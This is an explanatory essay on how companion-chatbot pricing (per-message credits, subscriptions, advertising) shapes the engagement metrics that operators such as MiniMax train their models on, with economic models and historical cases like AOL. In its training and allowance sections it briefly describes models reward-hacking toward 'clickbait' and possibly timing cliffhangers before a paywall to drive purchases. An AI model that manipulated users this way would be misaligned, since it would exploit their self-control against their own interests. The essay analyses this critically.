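# How per-message pricing shapes the behaviour companion AI operators train for

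## How companion apps charge and how their models are trained

A companion AI is a chatbot that a company offers for a simulated relationship with a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Rijo explains in *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026) that a companion keeps a persistent character and continues the relationship from one session to the next. An exchange with a general assistant ends once it has answered the user's question.

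A companion app's operator sets the prices and chooses or trains the model that users talk to. Some operators charge by the message, usually through credits that users buy in advance, which gives them a reason to want a model that people find hard to stop talking to. This incentive is stronger when messages bring in a larger share of the operator's income. What the operator measures during training determines whether the incentive affects the model's behaviour.

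### The apps and the size of the market

Replika, one of the older apps, lets each user create a single companion, with an animated body and a room to live in. Character.AI offers a large library of characters. MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, owns Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Chinese app Maoxiang. Several hundred smaller apps compete with these. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, cites counts of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. According to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*, the app stores carry almost 500. Many users are minors. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that Rauh and colleagues cite, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were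 regular users.

Companion apps' revenue is modest but growing fast. The analytics firm Appfigures, whose figures appear in BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), counted 220 million downloads up to July 2025 and $221 million of consumer spending over the apps' whole history. The top tenth of apps took 89% of the revenue. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, which was more than twelve times their revenue in the same quarter of 2023 and about two thirds of the earlier lifetime total. Part of the jump may come from counting different apps, so the two figures are better evidence of fast growth from a small base than of any exact rate. Consumers spend much more on other kinds of AI, and Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) attributes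 the record spending to subscriptions for practical tools.

A companion app can lose money even with a big audience, because the operator pays for the computing behind every reply. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. It had spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month, while PYMNTS puts its monthly revenue at just over $5.3 million. Its subscription income had never exceeded $2.8 million a month, according to *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], 2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) concludes that the company had already made its product worse for users and was still losing money.

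Besides its computing costs, Character.AI faced lawsuits from families over the suicides and self-harm of teenage users, CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" alongside its high costs. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform was still running and that it would wind the service down if no suitable buyer came forward.

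Operators have an innocent reason to charge by use, because each message adds to their computing bill. Under a fixed fee, the subscribers who talk most cost the most to serve, and a per-message price passes that cost on to them. Per-message pricing alone is therefore weak evidence that an operator is trying to keep users hooked.

### Ways of charging

A flat subscription is a fixed fee per month or year, however many messages the user sends. Metered pricing rises with use, whether the operator counts messages, minutes or tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Per-message pricing is the kind that counts messages. Operators usually charge this way through credits, a virtual currency that users buy in bundles and spend inside the app. Apps also call credits coins, gems or, confusingly, tokens. If an app sells 1,000 credits for $10 and takes five for each reply, the user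 has to calculate that a reply costs five cents.

The best evidence of how common these arrangements are comes from Rauh and colleagues, who in November 2025 examined the five companion apps with the largest user bases among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script through each app, first without paying, then after buying a little in-app currency, then after buying a subscription. All five apps sold subscriptions and had a currency, a known way of obscuring real spending. Users could spend the currency on items for the character, or on more or better AI-generated content. The researchers also found a default setting that put users on a paid chat model when free ones were available. Such paid chat is close to per-message pricing, but the app also sells a monthly plan.

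Many apps start with a message allowance, a fixed number of free or included messages after which the user must pay or wait. HiWaifu had a similar arrangement for features it listed as free, with a limit in small print beyond which the user had to pay. Subscriptions can also contain undisclosed allowances. The researchers complained that some apps did not tell buyers what each tier included, for example how many images they could generate. A plan with a monthly fee and a usage cap charges a flat rate only up to the cap. Other subscriptions sell features without changing how much the user can chat. Nomi subscribers, for instance, can create additional companions.

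Advertising requires no payment from the user. HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen video ad every time someone opened a chat. The operator of such an app earns more when users come back more often, but nothing extra when they write forty messages in one sitting instead of ten. An app that placed ads between messages would have an incentive much closer to that of an app that charges per message.

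According to 虎嗅网, ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang combines an auto-renewing subscription at 25 yuan a month with paid story chapters and a virtual currency called "cat food", sold at 100 units for 1 yuan. One user had spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months, about thirteen times the 75 yuan that the subscription costs for that period, so most of the money must have gone on extras. This user may not be typical, but the case shows that a cheap subscription does not limit spending when the same app also sells currency. The combination has worked for ByteDance. Maoxiang earned more revenue than any other generative AI app on Chinese iPhones in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of ByteDance's general assistant Doubao, although Maoxiang has had between one and two million active users in most months and Doubao has more than 200 million a day.

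Pure per-message billing, with no subscription or advertising beside it, looks rare. None of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined relies on it, and neither do Maoxiang, Talkie or Xingye. These are all large apps. It may be more common among the hundreds of small ones, but nobody has surveyed all their prices. When a large app does charge per message, it usually has other sources of revenue too, and the charge applies only to users who have used up their free or prepaid allowance.

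### The accounts of Talkie and Xingye

The size of that component can be estimated for one operator, MiniMax. The draft prospectus it filed in Hong Kong before its listing reports Talkie and Xingye separately from its other products and splits their revenue by source. In these figures, a "top-up" is a purchase of credits.

| Talkie and Xingye | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
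| Revenue | $0.76m | $19.46m | $18.75m |
| – advertising | none | $14.60m | $11.19m |
| – subscriptions | $0.59m | $3.96m | $6.60m |
| – in-app top-ups | $0.16m | $0.90m | $0.96m |
| Users who paid at least once | 119,700 | 585,500 | 1,390,400 |
| Average spending per paying user | $6 | $8 | $5 |
| Average monthly active users | 2.9m | 14.7m | 20.1m |

In the first nine months of 2025, advertising supplied about 60% of the revenue, subscriptions 35% and top-ups 5%. Payments for messages made up an even smaller share than top-ups, because users can also spend credits on other things. *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom*, a late-2024 KrASIA article, gives the example of a "gacha" system, a lottery in which users pay to draw character cards. Top-up revenue grew by about a third from the same nine months of 2024, while subscription revenue more than doubled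 and advertising revenue grew by 13%.

Talkie's average paying user spent $5 in nine months, or about 60 cents a month. MiniMax also reports 1.77 million paying users, but that number covers all its consumer products, including the video generator Hailuo AI, whose customers spent $56 each on average. These averages can hide a few people who spend a lot, and the accounts do not show how spending is distributed among Talkie's paying users.

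Before the filing, KrASIA reported a forecast of $70 million in revenue for MiniMax in 2024, much of it from Talkie, and described Talkie as relying mainly on subscriptions and in-app purchases. MiniMax's actual revenue that year was $30.5 million, and three quarters of the revenue from Talkie and Xingye came from advertising. Unaudited revenue figures for other companion apps also deserve caution.

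The financial section of MiniMax's filing explains how these payments relate to use. The company lists subscriptions, "token-based in-app purchases" and advertising as its sources of consumer revenue, and it has a separate accounting rule for each:

- It spreads a subscription evenly over the months that the fee covers.
- It books advertising revenue when a user views or clicks an advertisement.
- It books a consumable virtual item, something the user buys with credits and uses up, only when the user consumes it. A lasting item it spreads over the time it expects paying users to stay active.

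Suppose a user buys $10 of credits in March and spends half of them on consumable items by June. MiniMax received the $10 in March, but by June it has recorded only $5 as revenue and carries the other $5 as a liability. Its reported revenue therefore rises when users spend credits they already hold. This gives MiniMax a mild accounting reason to prefer active users to idle ones, mild because it has the cash either way. Advertising probably gives it a stronger reason, because advertising revenue also rises with use and is nearly twelve times as large as revenue from top-ups. Anyone who looked only at credits would miss most of the income that depends on how much people use the app.

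Inference, the computing that produces replies and other outputs for users, made up more than 90% of MiniMax's company-wide cost of sales in each year the filing covers. Cost of sales was 124.7% of revenue in 2023, so MiniMax spent more on serving its customers than it took from them, before paying for any research. The ratio fell to 87.8% in 2024 and 76.7% in the first nine months of 2025. Developers who rent MiniMax's models pay only by the token, so an operator that builds a companion app on one of them pays more with every message.

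MiniMax has since grown mostly in other lines of business. Its *Annual Report 2025* reports revenue of $79.0 million, including $53.1 million from consumer products. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows consumer revenue of $42.6 million, twice that of a year earlier, but sales to businesses and developers have overtaken it and the consumer share of the total has dropped to 37%. Cost of sales rose back to 82% of revenue. Both reports combine all consumer products in one line of their revenue tables, so they do not update the split between advertising, subscriptions and top-ups at Talkie and Xingye. In both, the company attributes the growth of its consumer revenue primarily to "higher user engagement" and a greater willingness to pay.

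### How an operator tunes a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It can continue a love letter or a tax form equally well, but it has no settled way of talking to anyone. The operator gives it one by training it further on example conversations, written by people or other models, whose replies it learns to imitate.

Imitation does not teach the model which of two plausible replies is better, so the operator also trains a reward model, a separate model that scores a candidate reply to a conversation. It usually learns from pairs of replies labelled with the one somebody preferred. In the standard formula, the probability that reply A is preferred to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are their scores, so if A scores two points higher, it should be preferred about 88% of the time. The preference can come from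 a paid annotator, a user's thumbs-up, or behaviour such as whether the user wrote back. A reward model trained on whether users wrote back will give high scores to replies that get people to write back, whether or not anyone at the company intended to make the model hard to leave.

The operator can then use the scores for selection or reinforcement learning. In selection, which engineers call best-of-N, the model writes several candidate replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If this training goes on too long, the model tends to produce replies that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Finally, the operator may run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new model or the old one and compares what the two groups do. The choice of measure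 matters as much here as it does in the reward model. An operator that keeps whichever version gets more messages is selecting for message volume, even if its training data didn't include message counts.

MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes these steps for M2-her, the model behind Talkie and Xingye. Until mid-2024, the company judged new versions mainly by A/B tests of user retention, time spent in the app and the number of turns per conversation, where a turn is one message. The tests took a week or more, and users with a long history with a character often rejected a new model because the character no longer sounded right, even when MiniMax considered the model better. The company therefore built an automatic test in which models play both the character and the user for 100 turns while another model looks for errors. Most of these are storytelling mistakes, such as confusing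 two characters or forgetting the plot. The test also penalises "AI Silence", a reply that gives the user no opening to respond, which is more relevant to how the apps make money. Human role-players would also call that a fault, so the rule is consistent with aiming for either good storytelling or longer conversations.

MiniMax first has pairs of models write synthetic conversations for training. It uses a reward model and best-of-N selection to keep the most engaging candidates, and has another model rewrite weak passages. It then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. A large team of paid annotators uses the live product as ordinary users would, and the company records their likes and dislikes, how often they regenerate replies, how long their sessions last and how many turns they take. MiniMax found that training on the raw signals pushed models towards "clickbait" or bland averages,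 so it filters the data, discards replies below a quality threshold and stops training early.

In the same analysis, session duration predicted satisfaction well, while the number of turns was a weaker and noisier signal. A company that depended on per-message fees would still have had a reason to favour turn count. MiniMax, which gets at most 5% of Talkie and Xingye's revenue from such fees, gave it less weight. Pricing could explain that decision, but so, equally well, could turn count being a poor measure of quality, and evidence from one company with one price structure cannot separate the two explanations. Engagement also remained part of the training, since time spent in the app is another measure of it, and one that suits an operator with a large advertising business.

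### Heavy use and compulsive use

Engagement is any use an operator can count, such as messages, session length or days active. Retention is the share of users who are still active a set number of days after they first opened the app, and churn is the share of paying users who stop paying in a given month. High engagement can occur with low retention. A MiniMax product manager told KrASIA that people who come to such apps for sexual content typically do not stay long, so they add little to retention even if they use the app heavily at first. In MiniMax's data, the number of turns drops sharply after the twentieth, and the company concluded that long-term retention depends on a stable emotional connection that forms within a limited number of turns. An operator that aims for retention may therefore train its model to build attachment, though novelty may be enough for one that aims only to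 raise the day's message count.

Heavy use simply means a lot of use, while compulsive use continues against the user's own wishes or interests. A housebound person who talks to a companion for three hours every evening, enjoys it and can afford it is a heavy user. Someone who has twice deleted the app, reinstalls it at night and loses sleep because of it is a compulsive user, though they may spend only forty minutes a day on it. The average Maoxiang user spends 14.8 minutes a day in the app, according to 虎嗅网, but that average is consistent with almost any proportion of compulsive users.

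Operators find it hard to distinguish compulsive use from satisfied use. Session logs record how long a user stayed and credit balances record what they spent, but neither records whether they wanted to stop. MiniMax's finding that long sessions predict satisfaction may well hold for most people, but its annotators are paid to be there, which makes them an odd group in which to look for compulsion. To find it, an operator would have to ask ordinary users whether they want to cut down, or look for signs such as repeated deletion and return, and then give that information some weight when choosing between models.

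## What each way of charging rewards: the economics

How much weight an operator gives such information depends partly on how much it gains or loses from one more message. Let m be the number of messages a user sends in a month and c the operator's cost of answering one. If the operator charges a price p per message, its monthly margin on that user is (p − c)m, so one more message adds p − c. With a flat monthly subscription fee F, the margin is F − cm, so one more message subtracts c. If the operator charges nothing and earns advertising revenue of a per message, the margin is (a − c)m, so one more message adds a − c.

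Suppose a user sends 1,200 messages a month, about 40 a day, and each costs the operator 0.5 cents to answer. After the operator retrains its model, the user sends 10% more messages. At illustrative prices, the three margins change as follows.

| | Metered, 2 cents a message | Subscription, $10 a month | Advertising, 0.7 cents a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one more message | +1.5 cents | −0.5 cents | +0.2 cents |
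| Monthly margin at 1,200 messages | $18.00 | $4.00 | $2.40 |
| Monthly margin at 1,320 messages | $19.80 | $3.40 | $2.64 |
| Change | +$1.80 | −$0.60 | +$0.24 |

Part of the gap comes from the prices chosen, since the metered user pays $24 a month and the subscriber only $10. At a metered price of 0.83 cents per message, both would pay $10 for 1,200 messages. The metered operator would then gain 40 cents from the retraining instead of $1.80, while the subscription operator would still lose money on it.

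The subscription operator can still gain if the new model also keeps people subscribed for longer. If a constant share of subscribers leaves each month (the churn rate), the average subscription in months is one divided by that share, so the lifetime margin on a subscriber is the monthly margin divided by churn. At 10% churn, the average subscriber stays ten months and yields a lifetime margin of $40. Retraining reduces the monthly margin to $3.40, so the operator gains only if churn falls below 8.5%, which means an average stay of nearly twelve months. The metered operator's lifetime margin starts at $180, and retraining adds $1.80 a month, so it gains even if users leave slightly sooner, as long as churn stays below 11%.

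Lower churn raises profit under all three ways of charging. Cutting it from 10% to 8.5% without changing the number of messages would add about $32 to the lifetime margin on the metered user, $7 on the subscriber and $4 on the user who sees advertisements. But an operator that sells only a flat subscription profits from a better model mainly by keeping people subscribed, though the model may also attract new subscribers or support a higher fee. Its most profitable customer feels attached to the character and seldom writes. A subscriber who sends 300 messages a month leaves a margin of $8.50, while one who sends more than 2,000 costs more than the fee. The operator therefore has reason to cap heavy users or move them to a cheaper model. It also has reason to make cancelling feel like abandoning someone, which can work against users' interests even if they send no more messages.

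Advertising rewards extra messages, as metering does, only while advertising revenue per message (a) is larger than the cost of a reply (c). If that revenue fell to 0.4 cents, every additional message would lose the operator a tenth of a cent. Cheaper computing would make extra messages more profitable. If the cost of a reply halved to 0.25 cents, the retraining would be worth $2.10 to the metered operator and 54 cents to the advertising operator, while the subscription operator's loss would shrink to 30 cents. The advertising operator's gain would more than double, so the incentive to train for message volume may be spreading to operators that charge their users nothing.

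### Meters, credits and allowances

The example assumes that the user's habits do not depend on the price, but people who can see the charges add up limit their use. A user with a firm budget of $24 a month buys 1,200 messages however engaging the model is, so the operator gains from a more engaging model only if the user raises that budget in response.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that gives a rough idea of how much people cut back when use costs them money. Among about 2,000 American adults, a randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, each hour of use cost them $2.50 in lost income, and they used the apps 39% less than the control group. A companion user who sends two messages a minute at 2 cents each pays a similar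 $2.40 an hour. If companion users reacted in the same way, someone who would send 1,200 messages for free would send about 730 if charged per message, and a 10% increase in messages would be worth $1.10 to the operator instead of $1.80. They may well react differently, since a conversation with a simulated partner is not much like a news feed, and paying a charge may feel worse than forgoing a reward.

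Many people dislike meters enough to pay extra to avoid them. Lambrecht and Skiera (2006), in *Paying too much and being happy about it*, call it flat-rate bias when a customer picks a flat rate although paying by use would have cost less. Some customers want insurance against an unusually expensive month. Others enjoy a service less while the charge is mounting, which economists call the taxi meter effect. Overconfidence can have the same result. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Overestimating Self-Control*, followed 7,978 members of three American health clubs over three years and calculated that those on flat contracts of more than $70 a month paid over $17 per expected visit, although they could have paid $10 a visit.

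Flat-rate bias is not universal. Schuster and Spann (2024) cite other studies in which customers paid by use when a flat rate would have been cheaper. When customers do have the bias, an operator can sell a $10 subscription to someone whose metered bill would have been $7. The operator then earns $3 more than it would by metering and has no reason to want more messages from that person. This may be one reason Talkie and Xingye earn much more from subscriptions than from top-ups, although their subscribers are also paying for features.

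Credits make users less inclined to ration their messages, because a user who holds 1,000 credits has already paid for them. While the user works through a bundle, each reply costs the operator half a cent and brings in no new cash. The operator receives more only when the balance runs out and the user buys again. If the user leaves with 200 credits unspent, the operator keeps the money and never has to produce the replies. An operator that sells credits therefore gains from heavy use only if users keep buying more.

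A message allowance makes this timing more important. Suppose an app gives 50 free messages a day and then sells 100 more for $2, and each message costs the operator half a cent. A user who continues from 40 messages to 50 costs the operator another 5 cents but then sees the offer, and each sale leaves a margin of $1.50. Those ten messages therefore pay for themselves if more than one in thirty of the users who reach the limit buy the bundle. Users who reach it halfway through an argument or a love scene will find it harder to wait until tomorrow than those who have just said goodnight, so they are more likely to buy. The operator therefore has a reason to want the fiftieth message to fall in the middle of such a scene, and a model trained on purchase data could learn to arrange this without anyone asking for it.

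### Users who misjudge their own future use

The analysis so far has assumed that users know what a month of messages will cost. Some economic models drop that assumption. In these models, people are present-biased, meaning they give extra weight to whatever is immediate, and naive to the extent that they overestimate their future self-control.

*Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) summarises a theory of contracts that DellaVigna and Malmendier published in 2004. In the theory, a firm offers customers who struggle with self-control a fixed fee plus a price for each use. For goods that take effort now and bring benefits later, such as gym visits, the firm does best to set the price per use below its cost. For goods that give pleasure now and cause regret later, it does best to set the price above cost. Naive customers accept the high price per use because they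 underestimate how much they will use the service, and so give that price too little weight. Customers who know their own weakness may also accept it, because the high price will restrain them. Whether the firm prices above or below cost does not depend on how naive the customer is, and the result also holds when firms compete.

Chatting late into the night with a companion fits the second kind of good, at least for someone who regrets it in the morning. The theory then gives the operator a reason to set p above c, and the margin p − c makes it worth training the companion to encourage extra messages. DellaVigna and Malmendier take the customer's tastes as fixed, but a companion operator can also change how tempting the next message is.

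Eliaz and Spiegler study a monopolist whose customers all want more once they start but differ in how far they foresee this. In their simplest example, a visitor to a casino wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6. After playing, the visitor would pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino offers games at $6 each, or a promotion in which the first game is free and ten more cost $49.99. A visitor who foresees the change chooses the ordinary price, plays once and pays $6. A naive visitor expects to play the free game and leave, so chooses the promotion and ends up paying $49.99. A companion app that gives away the first messages and then sells a large bundle of credits makes a similar offer.

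Eliaz and Spiegler prove that a firm's profit from a customer rises with the customer's naivety. Under fairly general conditions, the firm can achieve the highest profit with a three-part tariff, which has a fixed fee, one price per unit up to a threshold and another beyond it, but not with a fixed fee plus a constant price per unit. A message allowance is a tariff of this kind, with a price of zero up to the limit. By their account, an operator that wants to profit from users' misjudgements would prefer an allowance to a plain meter. The way companion apps charge is consistent with this, but an allowance is also an ordinary way to let people try a product, so the form of the price is only weak evidence of the motive.

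In the credit market described in Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (2010), competition does not protect customers. Borrowers sign a contract and later choose between repaying quickly and putting some of it off. Naive borrowers overestimate how keen they will be to repay. Competing lenders offer cheap credit to anyone who repays on schedule and charge large penalties to anyone who falls even slightly behind. Naive borrowers sign because they expect to be punctual, borrow too much because the credit looks cheap, and then pay the penalties. Even slightly naive borrowers end up much worse off than those who are not naive, since a small misjudgement is enough to trigger a large penalty. Banning large penalties for small delays can therefore leave borrowers better off. The equivalent in a companion app would be a plan that includes 1,000 messages and requires users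 to buy a $10 bundle to send the 1,001st.

These results may not fully apply to companion apps. In both models, customers are bound by the contract they signed, but a companion app user can leave and pay nothing more, so the operator can gain no more than the user spends before leaving. The welfare loss from present bias may also be temporary. *Long-Term Contracting With Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) shows that this loss vanishes as the contract gets longer, even for naive customers and even when the firm has the bargaining power. The result fails, however, if firms cannot observe how present-biased a customer is or cannot prevent the customer from dealing with rivals. Companion operators cannot stop users from opening another app, so the result probably does not apply to them.

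### Platforms that choose how addictive to be

In the models of naive customers, the product is fixed and the firm chooses the price. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) also lets the firm choose how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is worse for users overall, but each further minute on it is more tempting, so people are less willing to join but spend longer on it if they do. They know how addictive each service is before they decide. In the main version of the model, access is free and the platform earns in proportion to the attention it gets, as it would with advertising.

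In the functions behind their charts, a user who spends an amount t of attention on a single platform with addictiveness d gets a net benefit of 1 − e^(−(t − d)) − 0.5t, where 0.5t is the value of that time. If d is zero, the user does best by spending 0.69, for a net benefit of 0.15. A monopolist can raise d to 0.31. The user then spends 1.00, which is 44% more, and the net benefit falls to zero.

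Ichihashi and Kim then suppose platforms charge a price for access that does not vary with use. Every platform now sets addictiveness to zero, because additional attention earns it nothing, and making the service more addictive would also make it worse and lower the price people are willing to pay. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that flat subscriptions remove the motive to make a product addictive.

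The model has limits, some of which are acknowledged in the paper. If people divide a fixed amount of attention among two or more platforms, they can be better off with free, addictive services than with good ones that charge. Someone who drops one addictive service benefits a lot from spending the freed time on its rival, so each platform has to leave its users better off to keep them. In the model, users also join only once, with no monthly renewals, so the platform with a flat price has no churn to reduce and nothing to gain from a user's reluctance to cancel.

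Ichihashi and Kim do not consider prices that rise with use, but one can be added to their single-platform example. If the platform has no costs and charges per unit of attention, it does best with a price of 0.21 and addictiveness of 0.07. The user then gives it 0.41 units of attention, less than they would give a free service with no addictiveness. A metered platform therefore still makes its service addictive, but less than a quarter as much as one funded by advertising, because the charge already uses up most of the benefit that persuades the user to join. The platform earns 0.09, compared with 0.15 from a flat access price. One example with convenient functions proves little, but it suggests that an operator funded by advertising could have a stronger motive to make its service addictive than one that charges by the message, and that pure metering may be rare because it makes less money.

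More competition can make services more addictive. Ichihashi and Kim find that it lowers addictiveness when people have attention to spare, since a user can leave a bad service for a better one. When attention is scarce, competition raises addictiveness, because each platform can grow only by taking time from the others. In an example from *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a user stops opening an app once interest in it drops below a threshold. When rival apps become more addictive, the app's most profitable response is to become more addictive too. Because several hundred companion apps compete for users' time, this effect of competition is a more realistic worry than monopoly.

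The threshold in that example also represents the main restraint on operators, which is that users leave. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models an AI answer service that pays for every reply and must decide whether to put an advertisement in it. Advertisements bring in money at once but make users less likely to return, while replies without them build up experience that can lead to a subscription. The best policy is to show an advertisement only when its immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of leaving it out. In the paper's simulations, operators that relied heavily on advertisements earned more at first and then lost users, and switching to ad-free replies later did not fully repair the damage. The model has no metered price, but a prompt to buy credits involves a similar choice between money now and a user who may not come back.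 How well the restraint works depends on the operator's patience, and a company short of cash, as Character.AI was, may not be able to wait for the long-term value.

Operators with no financial reason to want a model that people find hard to leave can still end up with one. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) compares a platform to a well-meaning party host who sees guests finishing the crisps and keeps refilling the bowl, mistaking what they cannot resist for what they want. A platform that treats engagement as a sign of satisfaction can make the same mistake, as easily with a flat fee as with per-message pricing. Long, clinging conversations in an app that charges per message are therefore weak evidence that the pricing caused them, unless comparable flat-fee apps have fewer.

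### How large the self-control problem is

None of these models measures how much of their use people would rather avoid. Besides paying people to cut down, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave another randomly chosen group an optional tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, which in most cases they could not override on the spot. 78% set limits that constrained them and kept doing so to the end, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of the tool, which would have been of little use to people who had no trouble with self-control.

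Three to six weeks after the payments ended, the people who had received them were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is evidence of habit. Using an app today makes people want to use it more tomorrow, so one lapse in self-control makes later lapses more likely. Allcott and colleagues combine habit and self-control problems in a model and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Participants predicted the lasting effect of the payments quite accurately but hardly acted on it beforehand. In the weeks between hearing about the payments and receiving them, they cut their use by only 12% of the amount the model implies for someone who takes habit fully into account. Companion app users may likewise send free messages this week even though they know it will make next week's harder to resist.

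Naivety, however, looks small. The control group underestimated its use over the next three weeks by about 4%. On a simple meter at 2 cents per message, a user who expects to send 1,000 messages and sends 1,040 pays 80 cents more than planned. On the plan with 1,000 included messages and a $10 bundle beyond them, the same mistake costs $10. If companion users underestimate their use to a similar degree, an operator can earn little from their naivety with a simple meter and rather more with an allowance or large bundles.

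Self-control problems increase some people's use far more than others'. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that they added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An operator whose revenue rises with use would earn disproportionately from that 13%. Allcott and colleagues estimate the average loss to users at $4.62 over three weeks, but they stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still gain from it overall.

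These figures come from volunteers with an average age of 34 who used social media in 2020, during the pandemic. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems. Nobody has run the same experiment on companion apps. Users might find it easier to stop using them because there is no endless feed, or harder because stopping feels like leaving someone.

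### Predictions that evidence could test

If per-message pricing does push operators towards models that are hard to leave, several things should follow.

- When a service moves from metered to flat pricing, its customers should use it more, and the operator should stop trying to lengthen sessions and begin to restrain its heaviest users. AOL's switch from hourly charges to a monthly fee is an early case.
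- Operators that earn more from message charges should give message counts more weight when they score replies and compare models in A/B tests. Subscription businesses should give more weight to renewals.
- The pressure should come at different moments. A metered app has most to gain by holding on to a user who is about to end a conversation, a subscription app by holding on to one who is about to cancel.
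- In apps with a message allowance, cliffhangers and declarations of love should become more common just before the limit, and purchases should cluster just after it.
- If users' misjudgements are an important source of profit, the people who pay most, in a market where a few may supply much of the revenue, should be those whose spending most exceeds their own forecasts. Showing everyone a running total in ordinary money should then reduce spending.
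- As replies become cheaper to produce, apps that live on advertising should behave more like metered ones.

The strongest evidence against the idea that pricing shapes training would be a finding that flat-fee apps train for long conversations as much as metered apps do. Comparing companies cannot settle this cleanly, because they also differ in their users and skill. In a better test, one operator would randomly assign users to per-message or flat-fee pricing, tune a separate model to maximise income from each group, and compare how the two models respond when users try to say goodbye.

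## Earlier services billed by the minute or the message

America Online (AOL), the largest American online service of the 1990s, ran roughly half of that test in December 1996. It changed the price for millions of existing customers without changing the product, but it had no model to retune. Telephone chat lines, a dating site and an early AI companion are closer to the other half because their sellers could shape the conversation.

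### AOL's switch to a flat fee

AOL had charged $9.95 a month for five hours or $19.95 for twenty, plus $2.95 for each further hour. The new plan offered unlimited time for $19.95. Microsoft had announced a similar change a week earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AOL to Offer New Price Plan; TV Foray Planned*, so AOL was partly following the market. Rose's *Keyword*, a magazine feature from the time, describes flat-fee rivals trying to win the heavy users whose triple-digit monthly bills had kept AOL profitable. According to May 1996 figures on a Columbia University web page, two thirds of subscribers stayed within five hours, yet the average subscriber paid $18 a month. If the light users paid $9.95, the other third paid an average of about $34 and supplied more than 60% of the revenue.

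Use more than doubled after the change. According to New York Times figures quoted on the same page, members spent 45 million hours online in September 1996 and 102 million in December, and the average member's daily use rose from 14 minutes to 32. AOL's spokesman told The Harvard Crimson that the company had expected a rise of about 50%. Some of the extra time was idle, because customers who feared a busy signal stayed connected when they had nothing to do. But the increase lasted, and according to a later count, also kept at Columbia University, members were online for 23 hours a month, up from seven before flat pricing. On the old twenty-hour plan, 23 hours would have cost $28.80. AOL's service also improved and grew over those years, but the jump within three months is hard to explain by anything except the price.

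Under hourly billing, AOL earned $2.95 for each extra hour from customers over their limit, and this was almost all profit when a customer had wandered off without logging out. Once AOL charged a flat monthly fee, an extra hour brought in no more money and tied up a modem. AOL began asking subscribers every 45 minutes whether they wanted to stay logged on, and disconnected those who did not answer within ten minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AOL Disconnects Subscribers Who Don't Appear to Be Using Service*. CNNfn's *AOL hikes monthly fee* (1998) reported that the company raised the fee to $21.95 that year to cover the cost of the increased use.

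AOL therefore started to restrain use once it charged a flat fee, as the margin formulas predict. It is much less clear whether it had tried to lengthen sessions before then. It had limited means of doing so, because members spent much of their time on email and in about 7,000 chat rooms a night, where other members wrote the messages. A companion operator has more direct means, because its model writes every reply.

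The flat fee also let AOL profit from people who hardly used the service. CNNfn's *AOL pricing draws fire* (1996) reports that the company moved existing members to the unlimited plan unless they opted out, and mentioned this well down in a letter promoting the plan. A member who used three hours a month and missed that passage would have paid twice as much as before.

AOL did not lose its interest in long sessions for good, because advertising made members' time valuable again. In the autumn of 1996 it was already earning about $1.60 per member a month from advertising and other electronic commerce, according to The Motley Fool's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis*. The Roanoke Times' *On Line, 1 Price With Lots of Ads* (1996) describes the whole industry adopting flat fees and advertising together.

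### Premium-rate chat lines

British premium-rate services, which charge callers through the phone bill at well above the normal rate, began in January 1986. Terry Lewis, an MP who campaigned against them for years, told Parliament that families had received bills of £4,000, £5,000 and, in the worst case, £7,000 (Hansard, 1990). At 38p a minute, the standard daytime rate in 1990, £7,000 pays for more than 300 hours of calls.

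On group lines, up to a dozen callers talked to one another. On one-to-one lines, companies employed people, mostly young women, to talk to callers, usually about sex. Recorded games sent the caller from one part to another, and Lewis said they were "designed to keep the caller on the line". But many of the enormous bills came from the group lines, where the company supplied no conversation. The callers were often teenagers using their parents' phones, so they weren't the ones paying. Unlike AOL's subscribers, they had no reason to limit their time, which can explain the bills without any trick by the operator.

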